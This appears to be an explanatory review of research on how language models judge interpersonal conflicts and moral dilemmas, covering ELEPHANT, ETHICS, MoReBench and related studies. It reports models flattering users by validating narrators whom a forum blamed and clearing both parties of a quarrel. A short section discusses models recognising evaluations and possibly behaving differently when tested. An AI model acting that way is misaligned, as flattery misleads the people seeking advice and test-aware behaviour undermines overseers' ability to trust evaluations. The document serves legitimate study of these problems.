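To check the judge, three annotators labelled 450 replies, 150 for each dimension. The judge matched the majority label on 88% of replies for validation, 83% for indirectness and 85% for framing. It repeatedly counted advice about showing empathy to someone else as empathy for the user. Errors at this rate could distort a small difference between models, but they could not create a 50-point gap between models and people. The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the models tested, though other judges gave similar scores.

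The human baseline is a bigger concern than the judge. The top comments on a YTA post are often scathing, and a friend who heard the same story would probably be gentler. High scores for validation and indirectness therefore show that models don't write like Reddit commenters, which is not always a fault.

### What the models scored

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models between March and September 2025. On the open-ended requests, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the framing in 88%, compared with 60%. When the forum had blamed the narrator, the models exceeded the human rates by 50 points for validation, 57 for indirectness and 34 for accepting the framing.

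Gemini-1.5-Flash was the exception, validating blamed narrators about as often as the top commenters did and accepting their framing 21 points less often. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic than its predecessors, and it was much more direct than GPT-4o. But it still validated blamed narrators 45 points more often than people did and accepted their framing 41 points more often.

These dimensions should not be averaged into a single sycophancy score because they are only weakly correlated (0.00 to 0.19 across the models' replies to the open-ended requests). Models' rankings also depend on the kind of sycophancy tested. SycEval, which tests whether models change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objects, found Gemini more sycophantic than GPT-4o, while ELEPHANT found the opposite.

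Older reports often cite a different number, from the first version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues (May 2025). In that version, the eight models tested cleared 42% of blamed narrators on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. It had no paired posts, and it had five dimensions, including one for advice that only helps a person cope, such as breathing exercises, when their situation needs to change.

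### One quarrel told from both sides

The paired posts are meant to distinguish flattery from norms that are more lenient than the forum's. Cheng and colleagues started with 2,000 posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator. GPT-4o kept those in which the other party was clearly in the wrong and wrote a second version of each from that party's side. The tested model judges each version separately and may answer only YTA or NTA, so this part of the test needs no automatic judge. The moral sycophancy score is the share of pairs in which the model answers NTA both times.

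In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini judged the mother to be at fault but not the daughter, while GPT-4o judged neither to be at fault.

A model that answered NTA to everything would score 100% on the 1,591 original posts but fail all 1,591 pairs, because it would clear both parties. Accuracy on posts with blameless narrators therefore does not show whether a model can tell the parties apart.

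The opposite model, which answers YTA to everything, is just as useless, but it gets a perfect moral sycophancy score of 0 because it never clears both parties. The score therefore has to be read alongside the other possible outcomes, which the table gives as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Clears both (the score) | Clears only the original narrator, as the forum did | Clears only the other party | Blames both | No valid verdict on at least one post |
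|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers NTA (calculated) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers YTA (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin (calculated) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 51 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 15 | 41 | 16 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 73 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 56 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
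| Average of all eleven | 48 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Claude and Gemini share the best score for different reasons. Claude gave no usable verdict on half the pairs, and when it answered both posts, it cleared both parties 31% of the time. Gemini often blamed both. GPT-5 scored worse than either, but it singled out the party the forum blamed far more often than any other model did.

The score can also mislead someone who is trying to fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-8B to reduce validation, indirectness and framing together, and its moral sycophancy score fell to 0. But the trained model gave no valid verdict on 75% of pairs, blamed both parties in 23%, and almost never reproduced the forum's judgment. They also trained the same model to favour particular values in everyday dilemmas. Training for responsibility lowered the score from 69% to 23%, while training for honesty lowered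 it only to 59%. Such a fall is an improvement only if the model more often blames one party and not the other, rather than blaming both or not answering.

### When clearing both sides is reasonable

A double NTA looks like a contradiction, but it has at least three innocent explanations.

A person wrote the first post in each pair, but GPT-4o wrote the second, which may be faulty. If the rewrite leaves out the offence, its narrator looks blameless. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

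The rewriting prompt adds a further risk, because it instructed GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If a post ends with that second question, the person being judged is still the original narrator, so NTA would be the forum's answer. In most of the published examples, the question is about the new narrator, but two of the nine open with a complaint about what someone else did. Anyone who reuses the pairs should check whom each question is about.

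Both parties may also be blameless. In one original post, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. In the rewritten version, the niece asks whether she is wrong to feel disappointed after a three-week visit. A sensible person could decide that neither is wrong and choose NAH on the forum, but a model with only two labels would have to answer NTA to both posts. GPT-4o's filter was supposed to remove such cases but missed this one. Allowing all the forum's labels would help, because NTA would then mean that the other party is at fault, and two NTA verdicts would contradict each other.

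Finally, each narrator may present different evidence. People describe their own conduct generously, so a model that accepts each account could clear both narrators without any tendency to please the user. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the story was about "someone" instead of the user. The rate at which models cleared both narrators rose from 48% to 54% on average, and from 22% to 36% for GPT-5, even though more pairs lacked a valid verdict. If models cleared narrators only to please the user, the rate should have dropped. The models seem to side with the person whose viewpoint the story takes, whether or not that person is the user. Some may instead be lenient with everyone.

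The distinction matters to a developer because a model that accepts one-sided accounts needs to learn to ask what the other person would say, and making it less warm would not teach it that. Two people who quarrel and consult the same chatbot each come away feeling justified either way.

The 48% average is thus probably too high as an estimate of flattery. Checking this would require human verdicts on the rewritten posts, which are missing. If readers who saw only the rewritten version still blamed its narrator, a model's NTA verdicts on both versions would be hard to justify, but if they often cleared that narrator too, the problem would be in the rewrite.

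### What approval does to the person asking

In March 2026, *Science* published the final version of the study in which models cleared 51% of the narrators who had been judged at fault. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 11,587 prompts. These consisted of the advice requests and YTA posts that ELEPHANT also uses, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. They measured the *action endorsement rate*, which is the share of replies that approve of what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove.

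The paper's statement that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" refers to percentage points, though some readers have taken it as a relative increase. The caption to the results describes each number as a difference from the human baseline. For the YTA posts that baseline is 0%, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The Decoder also reports the numbers as points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' excess was 48 points, so the models endorsed it about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%. The headline figure of 49 may be the average for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47).

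These rates look starker than they are, for two reasons. First, they exclude replies that take no clear position, and on the advice requests the typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 replies. Second, the baseline for the YTA posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts where the crowd had decided against the narrator. Individual commenters may well have disagreed with that verdict.

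The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the narrator of an AITA post that the forum had judged YTA and GPT-4o had cleared. Each read a reply that approved or disapproved of the narrator's conduct. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to approve or disapprove. The table shows the difference in average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, between participants who received approval and those who received disapproval.

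| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or to AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgments, although people said they trusted an AI less.

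The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants in trials often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism, and part of the gap may come from people softening when a model told them they were wrong. In the live chats, no crowd had judged the conflicts. Some participants were probably in the right, and for them an apology was not necessarily the better outcome. Still, the results show that a chatbot's verdict can change what people intend to do after a single conversation.

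Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. Developers who train on such ratings may unintentionally reward approval. Cheng and colleagues found more validation in the preferred replies of several preference datasets.

### Chat window and programming interface

Researchers usually reach a model through its *application programming interface* (API), which lets software send prompts directly. The public mostly uses a chat window, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters or other features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. They tested whether API results also hold in the chat window.

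Their study, from November 2026, used 1,000 of ELEPHANT's YTA posts and 1,000 of its pairs. They sent each prompt to four models through the API and submitted it three times through the chat window, each time in a new conversation. The table combines the four dimensions. The figures are rates with no human baseline subtracted.

| Model | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
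| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

ChatGPT accepted the narrator's framing 30 points more often in the chat window than through the API, and it cleared both sides of a conflict 24 points more often. Claude was 31 points more indirect in the chat window. DeepSeek showed less moral sycophancy there, clearing both sides in 43.0% of pairs, compared with 82.3% through the API.

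Chance does not explain these gaps. All three chat runs agreed on 91.4% of the pairs, and setting the API's temperature to zero, where the company allowed it, left the conclusions unchanged. The cause remains unknown. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but a cultural influence on the model should also appear through the API. Hidden instructions in the chat product would be a simpler explanation. The researchers could not control how much ChatGPT reasoned, so the amount of reasoning may also have differed between the chat product and the API.

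These were the newest models in any of the ELEPHANT studies discussed here, but the companies had released newer ones by December 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to which current assistant flatters least. They do show that moral sycophancy remained common in 2026 products, and that an API score may be too low or too high for the assistant people actually use.

### Better arguments, same bias

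A model that argues more carefully about moral conflicts might also judge them more independently. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model.

The study used 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic program confirmed that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared its own answers two at a time, in both orders, and training rewarded the answers it judged better argued. This standard was reasonable because the model's choices between arguments on other topics usually matched people's choices when people strongly preferred one argument.

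| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model wrote "must" and "should" more often, hedged less, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. Yet it cleared both parties almost as often as before. A researcher who tested only the effect of reordering the options would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved. Reordering the options doesn't change who tells the story, so that test can't show whether the verdict depends on the storyteller.

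The framing rates of 5–8% are far below ELEPHANT's 88% for advice requests. This gap mainly reflects how much the measure depends on the judge. The tested model scored its own replies, and a larger model flagged framing in the same replies at a very different rate, although it also found an increase after training. The rates are therefore informative only for measuring changes within the study.

Putting four well-chosen example answers in the prompt, without any training, had a larger effect. It cut the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides to 26.8%, whereas randomly chosen examples left it at 48.8%. But with the well-chosen examples, the model also became more likely to accept the user's framing, which it did in 29.0% of posts. Testing only one of these behaviours would therefore have given the wrong impression of the change.

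## Checking whether the score reflects character or only knowledge

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model's verdicts can become steadier without its moral judgment improving. A high score on any single moral test is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have good dispositions, know what people usually call wrong, or simply be good at tests.

Researchers treat this as a question of *construct validity*, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) defines as accumulated evidence for interpreting a score as a sign of some underlying trait. For a moral test, much of that evidence comes from three checks:

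- The score should not merely follow something else, such as general capability (*discriminant validity*).
- It should agree with other measures of the same trait (*convergent validity*).
- It should predict what the model does outside the test (*predictive validity*).

### What ETHICS contains

ETHICS, the test of common moral knowledge, is a useful case because researchers have compared models' scores on it with their capability and conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the test into five parts, four based on traditions in moral philosophy.

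| Part | What the model has to decide | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 27,000 |
| Duties | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a job or role, is reasonable | 25,000 |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | 40,000 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs |
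| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | 21,000 |

Paid workers wrote nearly all of the examples. In the part on duties, for instance, one person asks another to walk the dog, and the model has to judge excuses, such as the dog having gone out half an hour ago or the neighbours not walking theirs. The rest, about half of the commonsense part, are Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement on whether the narrator was in the wrong, which excludes nearly every real dispute.

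For justice, duties and virtue, the examples come in groups of similar sentences, and the model gets credit only if it judges every sentence in the group correctly. Someone guessing on four yes-or-no questions would get all four right about 6% of the time. In 2020 the best model averaged 71% across the five parts, and 48% on a harder set that excluded examples superficial clues give away.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set aside about 1,000 posts on which Reddit users were split. Given one disputed post and one clear one, a model should be less certain about the disputed post. The best model of 2020 did this 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could evidently answer obvious cases correctly without reliably identifying which cases were hard.

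### Do more capable models simply score higher?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these results that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then set the scoring of every safety test so that higher meant better behaviour, and compared the models' ranking on each test with their ranking by capability.

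| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |

For comparison, pairs of capability tests correlated at 0.68 on average. That comparison slightly exaggerates how closely ETHICS follows capability, because a combination of twelve tests contains less noise than a single test. Still, a correlation of 0.82 means capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the models' ETHICS ranks, leaving one third for moral training, chance and everything else.

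The content of ETHICS is still moral despite this. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model has to understand a story before it can recognise an unreasonable excuse in it. But a company could raise its ETHICS score just by building a larger model and then present the rise as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues call the MACHIAVELLI correlation low because they count anything below 0.40 as low, but −0.50 is a moderate correlation in the wrong direction. A correlation near zero wouldn't show that a test is good either, because random scores would also produce one.

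All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later tests of moral reasoning show a different pattern. On *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark with expert-written scoring criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7 and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, according to a reanalysis in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, none of eight measures of the models' writing, such as length and sentence complexity, reliably predicted how advanced their moral reasoning appeared. But with eight predictors and only 13 models, that analysis could detect only a very strong relationship.

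A new moral test should therefore be published with the correlation between its own scores and model capability, calculated on current models. If the correlation is high, comparing models of similar capability is more informative than ranking all models together.

### Do moral measures agree with each other?

Moral foundations theory predicts that a model scoring high on care will also score high on fairness, because both values protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together, so their scores should also rise and fall together. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the expected pattern for the three group values but no strong link between care and fairness. Care instead correlated with sanctity and authority. The paper attributes this to all developers trying hard to prevent toxic output. If so, a model's care score partly measures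 its safety training, and the theory's labels don't mean quite the same thing for models as for people.

Two tests can also disagree even when each gives consistent results. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave models two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete violations. The models answered each questionnaire consistently, but the values they endorsed in the abstract conflicted with their judgments of specific acts.

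Another check is whether the model separates moral quality from other kinds of quality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) has models rate sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar, both from −10 to 10. A spelling mistake in a sentence about theft should not lower its morality rating. The study concludes that some models conflate different kinds of good.

### The same verdict with different motives

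People judge an act partly by why they think someone did it, so a model could agree with them about who behaved well but attribute quite different motives to the person. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for services never provided. In different versions, the physician stays silent or reports the colleague to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

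The human ratings came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. Five models rated the same story while simulating people whose ages, genders and student status matched those samples, with 200 simulated people for each version of the story and each sample. Both the people and the models rated the physician's character and four possible motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The table uses the smaller human sample and shows how much the average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

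| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the physician more favourably for reporting the fraud. But people did not take the report as a sign of greater concern for others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. Every model gave higher ratings for concern for others, and no model's hostility ratings rose as much as people's did. Suspected hostility also counted against the physician's character in people's ratings. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

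Character ratings alone can overstate agreement. Their correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95 for this sample, but each compares just four averages, one per version of the story. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would reach 0.90 by chance about one time in twenty. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the press almost identically.

A model that gives these charitable ratings might detect hostility but avoid mentioning it, perhaps because its training discouraged accusing people, or it might hardly detect hostility at all. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to tell these possibilities apart by looking inside Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google.

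They used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal numbers how strongly some property is present. To train them, the researchers took 70 everyday events and wrote four versions of each, which differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They then gave Gemma the physician's story and recorded the probe's reading at the point where the model was about to give its rating. Both numbers were put on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when the physician reported the fraud internally:

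| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two unfavourable motives, Gemma's rating of the physician's virtue roughly matched the internal reading from the probes, so there is no sign that the model detected malice without reporting it. For the two favourable motives, its rating was well above the probe reading.

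The evidence is firmer for hostility than for self-interest. When the physician's wish to harm the colleague was explicit in the story, the hostility probe's reading rose to 0.90 or more, so the probe can detect that motive. But adding a rivalry over a job raised the model's self-interest rating by 0.50 and the self-interest probe's reading by only 0.03, which suggests that this probe misses some of what the model uses for its rating.

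Free-text answers gave a similar result. When people were asked why an insurance employee had acted as he did, 8.5–16.3% mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, depending on the version. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to 55–93%. The model can therefore recognise spite, but rarely gives it as a motive unless the text supplies a reason for it.

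The internal readings come from one model and one story, although four Claude models from 2026 gave ratings with broadly the same charitable pattern. Kindness alone does not explain the pattern, because Gemma gave a physician who stayed silent lower ratings than humans did on every motive, including the good ones.

In tests built on forum posts, a model may also clear a narrator whom the forum blames because it missed the narrator's spite. For example, commenters may have read a "helpful" remark to a sister-in-law as a dig, while the model took it at face value. The verdict alone can't show whether the model condones spite or didn't notice it, but a follow-up question about the narrator's motives could.

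### Conduct in text games

The only two interactive tests in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues both used games that people had written as entertainment.

Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues released in 2021, uses 25 text adventures. Each game describes a scene, the program types a command such as "open the door", and the game describes the result. The researchers annotated the games' code to record every morally significant action, whether it is good or bad, and how serious it is. Most of the text has no moral content, so the program also has to detect the parts that do. The same team used a model trained on ETHICS to steer the game-playing programs away from actions the model classified as wrong. This reduced harmful actions without hurting progress in the game, which shows that moral knowledge can govern conduct if a developer connects the two.

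MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than half a million scenes. The player picks from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. Language models labelled the scenes in advance, so the benchmark also counts how often a player seeks power, harms others or breaks moral rules, for example by lying or stealing. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically.

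Ren and colleagues' correlations allow a rough test of whether moral knowledge predicts this conduct. If capability correlates at 0.82 with ETHICS scores and at −0.50 with MACHIAVELLI scores across the same models, the two moral tests cannot correlate with each other at more than about 0.08, and the correlation could be strongly negative. Among those models, doing well on ETHICS did not predict behaving well in the games.

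However, bad conduct in a game is not clear evidence of bad character. Many of these stories reward ambition and deceit, and an honest person might rob a fictional merchant. More capable models may have scored worse partly because they better understood how to win. A model may also act differently when harmful acts earn points in a story than when it has access to someone's real email account.

### What models call right, predict and choose

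It takes less work to question a model about the same act in several ways. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes had four levels of severity, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" With different crimes and wordings, this made 1,296 prompts, each run three times.

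All six models usually said that reporting an offender was right, with a median rate above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. In a case where a best friend was breaking into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right because "personal relationships shouldn't outweigh" the duty to act, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. When the models answered for themselves, they mostly chose what they had called right.

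The study calls this an inconsistency and a lack of social sensitivity. That seems too harsh, because someone who reports a crime while expecting others not to is being principled. The third question records only a stated intention, which is a more serious problem. The model had no one to report to and no friend to lose. Its answers about what is right and what it would do may have matched because it could answer both questions by reciting the norm. "Yes" also meant reporting in every case, so a bias towards that word could have raised both rates.

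Choices also depend on the role a model is given. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had models decide on behalf of a named person, for example how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The models first read about a good, neutral or bad thing the person had once done, which was taken from Social Chemistry 101 and unrelated to the decision. These histories systematically changed the models' choices. An assistant that keeps a record of a user's past behaviour could be affected in the same way.

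*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares self-description with behaviour more directly. The 25 models answered a questionnaire about themselves and replied to prompts meant to show how they behave. Human raters scored the 2,500 replies for the same five traits and, as the title indicates, these ratings diverged from the self-descriptions. The traits, such as boldness, concern personality rather than morality, but the design would suit a moral test. A researcher could ask a model whether it tells people when they are wrong, then count how often it does so with narrators the forum has blamed.

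### When a model recognises a test

Even observed conduct can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) examined the first part of this problem, whether models can recognise a test, by asking them to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 83% is best read as a lower limit.

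A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, a researcher has to keep the moral situation the same and change only the signs of a test. Forum posts contain many such signs, since a long account of a quarrel followed by a request for one of five labels looks nothing like an ordinary conversation. As described earlier, models blamed narrators far less often when given the post without instructions, but the change in format could explain that even if the models were unaware of being tested.

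A better comparison would present the same quarrel twice in free text. In one version, the user would mention it while discussing something else, such as plans for a family dinner. In the other, it would be labelled as part of a test of moral judgment. If the verdicts matched, it would matter little whether that model recognises the test. If the model assigned more blame in the labelled version, the published score would describe how it behaves when tested rather than the advice people get.

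### The dispute over moral competence

Haas and colleagues argue in the *Nature* paper mentioned at the start that acceptable answers do not show moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises one of their reasons as the *facsimile problem*, meaning that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Another reason is that moral situations mix relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

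Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to test models on unfamiliar cases, changing one detail at a time. A competent model should change its answer when the detail is relevant and keep it otherwise. According to UAB Reporter, one of the team's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey of 69 papers. Nearly every test presents a case in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter, and they compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. Only three of the papers tested whether a model notices that it needs more information, and none tested whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict.

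MoReBench seemed to support the sceptics, since leading models scored only about 60–75% on it. It has 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each dilemma, experts wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected, and an automatic judge decides whether the model's answer meets each criterion.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar reply, based on three results, that these scores reflect the test more than the models.

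1. **Models can list the considerations when asked to.** The experts had written lists of criteria, while the models had written essays, and an essay need not mention everything. Given the experts' task, three leading models produced lists that covered 84–89% of the experts' points on 100 cases. Their essays had covered 68–72%.
2. **Models also list points that the experts left out.** On 100 cases chosen to favour the experts, the models' lists contained 5,748 points missing from the experts' lists, which in turn contained 2,542 missing from the models'.
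3. **Many of the experts' criteria were too narrow.** MoReBench's own instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, and GPT-5.4 judged that 44% did not comply. After two models had rewritten these, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. But small models from 2023 and 2024 did almost as well, covering 81–86% of the experts' points, although their essays scored only 53–58%. Llama 3.2 3B came within eight points of the best model, so the task measures an ability that nearly every model has. Listing the relevant considerations is also a different skill from deciding which matters most in a particular quarrel.

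The second result is weaker than the totals suggest. Most of the models' extra points concern how to present or carry out an analysis, such as framing it in a balanced way, giving practical steps or admitting uncertainty. On consequences, duties, rights and roles, the models and the experts were nearly even, adding 1,448 and 1,330 points respectively.

Rewriting the criteria to be more general makes them easier to meet, so scores would have risen whether or not the originals were unfair. Every model gained between 17 and 21 points, and the gap between the best and worst narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. The new version may be fairer, but it distinguishes less well between models. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and was also one of the models that benefited.

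MoReBench adjusts scores for length so that models can't score higher just by writing more. Kierans and colleagues say this rewards short answers that meet the criteria without showing any reasoning. An answer can also mention a consideration without using it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and Lazar co-wrote both the sceptical survey and the reply. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models judge for the right reasons, and that models may fail in messier situations. They also point out that no one has given people the original essay task, so we can't tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a thoughtful person's.

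Some of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. If it means identifying and weighing considerations in a well-described case, the evidence now favours Zhu and Lazar on identifying them but is less clear on weighing them. Competence in either sense does not determine how a model will act.

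### Agreement with a crowd is not the same as being right

A test could pass all the checks so far and still reward the wrong answers. Kierans and colleagues distinguish predicting how a given population would judge a case from reaching a judgment that follows from a moral principle applied to the relevant facts. A model can do either without the other. It may predict the population's verdict perfectly with no valid argument for it, or argue soundly from a principle to a verdict that the population rejects.

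Snoswell and colleagues go further and doubt that most difficult cases have a single correct answer that a vote could reveal. Even sensible people can produce a combined opinion that makes no sense. Suppose three commenters agree that a man is at fault only if he broke a promise and had no good excuse.

| | Did he break a promise? | Did he lack a good excuse? | Is he at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
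| First commenter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second commenter | Yes | No | No |
| Third commenter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commenter's answers are consistent, but most commenters say he broke a promise, most say he had no good excuse, and most say he is not at fault. A model that matched the majority on every question would therefore contradict itself.

This objection has less force for the clearest cases. If 95 of a hundred voters condemn an act, a model's approval of it needs a good explanation. But even then, the verdict can depend on who votes. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, annotators in India matched the official answers 93.9% of the time, so some answers the test counts as errors may reflect cultural differences. A crowd can also be nearly unanimous and wrong, as majorities in the past were about slavery.

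Snoswell and colleagues propose judging whether a model is *reasonable* instead. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Three quarters of the papers they surveyed compared models with a reference answer, and only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable.

Forum data can support part of such a test. If 28 people in a thread say the narrator was not at fault and 12 disagree, a researcher could accept either verdict from the model, score its reasons, and mark a verdict wrong only if almost no one defends it. Someone would still have to judge whether the range of verdicts people defend is acceptable, and vote counts can't settle that without a moral argument.

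## Tracing moral dispositions to the web text a model was trained on

Even a well-validated score doesn't show where a model's tendencies came from. Researchers have used three main methods to trace them to the training text. The weakest is to probe a base model, which shows what the model has encoded by the end of pretraining but not which text is responsible. The second is to search the training data for passages that match a model's answer, which identifies particular documents, though a match can be a coincidence. The third is to train otherwise identical models on different text, and only this can show how the text affects a model's tendencies.

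### Moral directions

A model represents a text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If bad acts tend to lie on one side of that space and good acts on the other, the line from bad to good is a *moral direction*. A text's position along this line serves as its moral score.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, in *Language Models have a Moral Dimension*, the 2021 preprint of the 2022 study mentioned earlier, found such a direction in BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and converted each question into numbers. They then calculated the direction along which the questions differed most. The score of any new phrase is

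score = *u* · *m*

where *u* is the list of numbers for the phrase and *m* is the moral direction. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, received −1.

To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students and, in a second study, to 234 people online. The scores correlated strongly with the share of people who answered yes. BERT had received no moral labels, so its training text must have supplied much of this pattern. But the researchers had chosen verbs that were clearly positive, neutral or negative, so the main difference between the verbs was likely to be how good or bad they were. Even so, the direction accounted for only 26% of the variation among the questions.

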